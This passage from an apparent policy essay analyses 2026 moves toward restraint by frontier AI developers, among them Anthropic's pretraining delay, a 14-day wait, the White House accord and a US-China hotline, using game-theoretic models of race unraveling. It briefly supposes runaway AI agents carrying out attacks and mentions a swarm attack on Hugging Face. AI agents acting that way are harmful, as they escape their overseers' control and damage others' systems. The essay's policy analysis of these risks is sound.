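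In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) described further steps by Anthropic, including postponing the pretraining of its next model from November until January. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns its basic capabilities from a large body of data. Amodei wrote that the main purpose was to improve the security of the model's weights and "the quality of its alignment", according to Landymore's *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (2026). He called the delay of at least six weeks very substantial, because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Anthropic loses less than six weeks of progress, however, because it continued its smaller-scale research, which Amodei acknowledged would make up for some of the delay, according to UA.News' *A six-week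 pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026).

Anthropic also stopped using newly trained frontier models for research on future models during the new models' first 14 days, except for safety work. Amodei said this period could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). He wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend. Such a wait would limit how quickly a leader could use one model to build the next, and so how fast a small lead could become decisive.

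The difference between 14 days and 60 is what one would expect if developers can choose how much to restrain themselves. In the earlier example, a developer's loss from restraint rose with the square of the restraint. If a 60-day wait counts as full restraint, a 14-day wait provides 23 per cent of the restraint for about 5 per cent of the loss. A company can accept that loss alone, even if it doubts that its rivals will follow, but it will want them bound by the same rule before it waits longer.

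Amodei still regards a complete stop as "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states might build AI first, that the technology would bring great benefits, and that it can be built safely. Thezvi pointed out that these reasons leave open whether Amodei would want a pause that included every relevant party. In January, Amodei had agreed with Hassabis that he would want one. If he still holds that view, the obstacle is doubt about whether rivals would stop too, which verification could reduce. If he would rather continue development even when everyone could stop, verification would not change his mind.

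### Agreements between governments and companies

A government can enforce restraint even when rivals can no longer punish each other, provided that it can still control the winner. The agreements of September 2026 do not provide for such enforcement. President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company agreed to monitor its models during training and deployment, and to have an internal team check that the controls work. An outside auditor or evaluator would also test the controls, and an independent board committee would oversee the results.

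The accord could reduce accidental breaches, and an outside auditor might notice deliberate ones. But the accord does not limit the pace of development, so a company could race at full speed without breaking it. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the signatories also did not name a common auditor or agree on a single way of testing. They promised to meet to set standards and wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" (reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). For now, a company that broke the accord in a final stage would face no penalty under it.

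That same month, the United States and China agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on advanced AI. Neither government promised to slow down. The hotline could still help prevent mistaken retaliation. If runaway agents caused an attack, a government could explain this before its rival treated the attack as sabotage. In a final stage, the hotline's value would depend on whether the rival believed the explanation.

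Amodei supports coordination with China but also wants to restrict its access to advanced chips and protect American models from theft, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* explains. These aims can conflict. A large American lead would give US companies time to finish safety work, but if China expected to fall hopelessly behind, it would have less reason to cooperate and more reason to consider sabotage. In Stafford and Trager's model, too wide a gap also rules out agreement.

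Legislation would be stronger than the accord. In his November essay, Amodei outlined a law that would require companies to assess their models' risks, submit the models for testing, admit embedded evaluators, observe the waiting period and meet safety thresholds before advancing further. The government could block models it judged unsafe, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Such a law would remove the worry that cautious companies lose ground to careless ones, at least within the United States.

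Thezvi supports most of these ideas but doubts that the risk assessments would constrain companies much, because a company could follow the wording of the rules while evading their purpose. Brivael Le Pogam, an AI entrepreneur quoted by Freedom Bunker, objected that the plan relies on officials whom nobody would oversee, and that established companies could use the rules to keep out competitors. If regulators favored the leading company, its rivals could not count on them to punish it in a final stage.

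Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligent AI permanently. OpenAI has proposed a looser restriction, an adjustable limit on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. Either measure could keep a decisive final stage from arriving, which would leave developers in a contest with no known end. But every developer would have to comply. If one secretly evaded the limit while the rest obeyed it, the rest would be much less able to respond.

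### Whether the record looks like unraveling

The main changes in 2026 have mostly been toward more restraint. If developers were reasoning backward from a final stage, we would expect them to have abandoned restraint as that stage seemed to come closer.

| Month | Change | Effect on restraint |
|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic drops its pledge to pause without adequate safeguards | Weaker |
| April | OpenAI leaves the stop-and-assist promise out of its new principles | Weaker |
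| September | Anthropic and OpenAI pledge to admit evaluators; OpenAI pauses some training; six companies sign the White House accord | Stronger |
| November | Anthropic delays pretraining and adopts a 14-day wait; OpenAI decides to publish its progress | Stronger |

The changes in February and April look most like unraveling, because both weakened promises that would matter most near the end of a close race. But a company can also drop such a promise because it fears losing customers and investors now, and it would have the same fear in a race with no end. Neither the policy change nor Altman's principles show that the companies expected retaliation to stop working, which is the evidence needed to attribute these changes to a final stage.

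The later changes came as many forecasters, including Lifland and colleagues, were moving up their predicted dates for highly capable AI. In September, Amodei said he wanted a slower pace because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a more capable swarm might do. He urged every developer to act as if the incident had happened to it. His reasons fit Fudenberg and Koh's models, in which greater danger favors restraint, better than they fit unraveling.

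They also fit simpler explanations. Both companies were under public pressure after the incident and had reason to show that they could govern themselves. According to Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол*, Anthropic expected Democrats to take control of Congress in January 2027, and a company that expects regulation has an interest in shaping it. Restraint may also have been good for business. Anthropic had listed its shares on 19 November, in an offering that raised $81.3 billion. The shares rose about 8 per cent on the morning it announced the delay, as Parekh (2026) noted in *AI*. One day's trading does not show why investors bought, but they evidently did not treat a six-week delay as a serious loss.

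The mutual pledges are also weak evidence against unraveling because a developer that intended to break them in a final stage could still make them now. Admitting six evaluators or waiting 14 days is a small burden for a company compared with what it would gain from a decisive victory. In the reputation model of Kreps and colleagues, even a selfish player cooperates until the end is near.

The companies have not behaved as if they were playing grim trigger, either. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, while OpenAI and Anthropic were calling for a slower pace. Anthropic announced its delay anyway. But Anthropic and OpenAI had also kept releasing frontier models, and Google had not promised to stop, so it is unclear whether any of them regarded these releases as a betrayal.

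Anthropic's next decisions could provide better evidence. Amodei said the delay would last beyond January if the company was not satisfied with its progress on security. Resuming on schedule would reveal little, because he had already announced the date. It would be more telling if Anthropic shortened the 14-day wait just as its models became able to build their successors, with no new breach by a rival or change in the law. If rivals also began to drop their own restraints before that point because they expected the same move, the pattern would look much more like unraveling.
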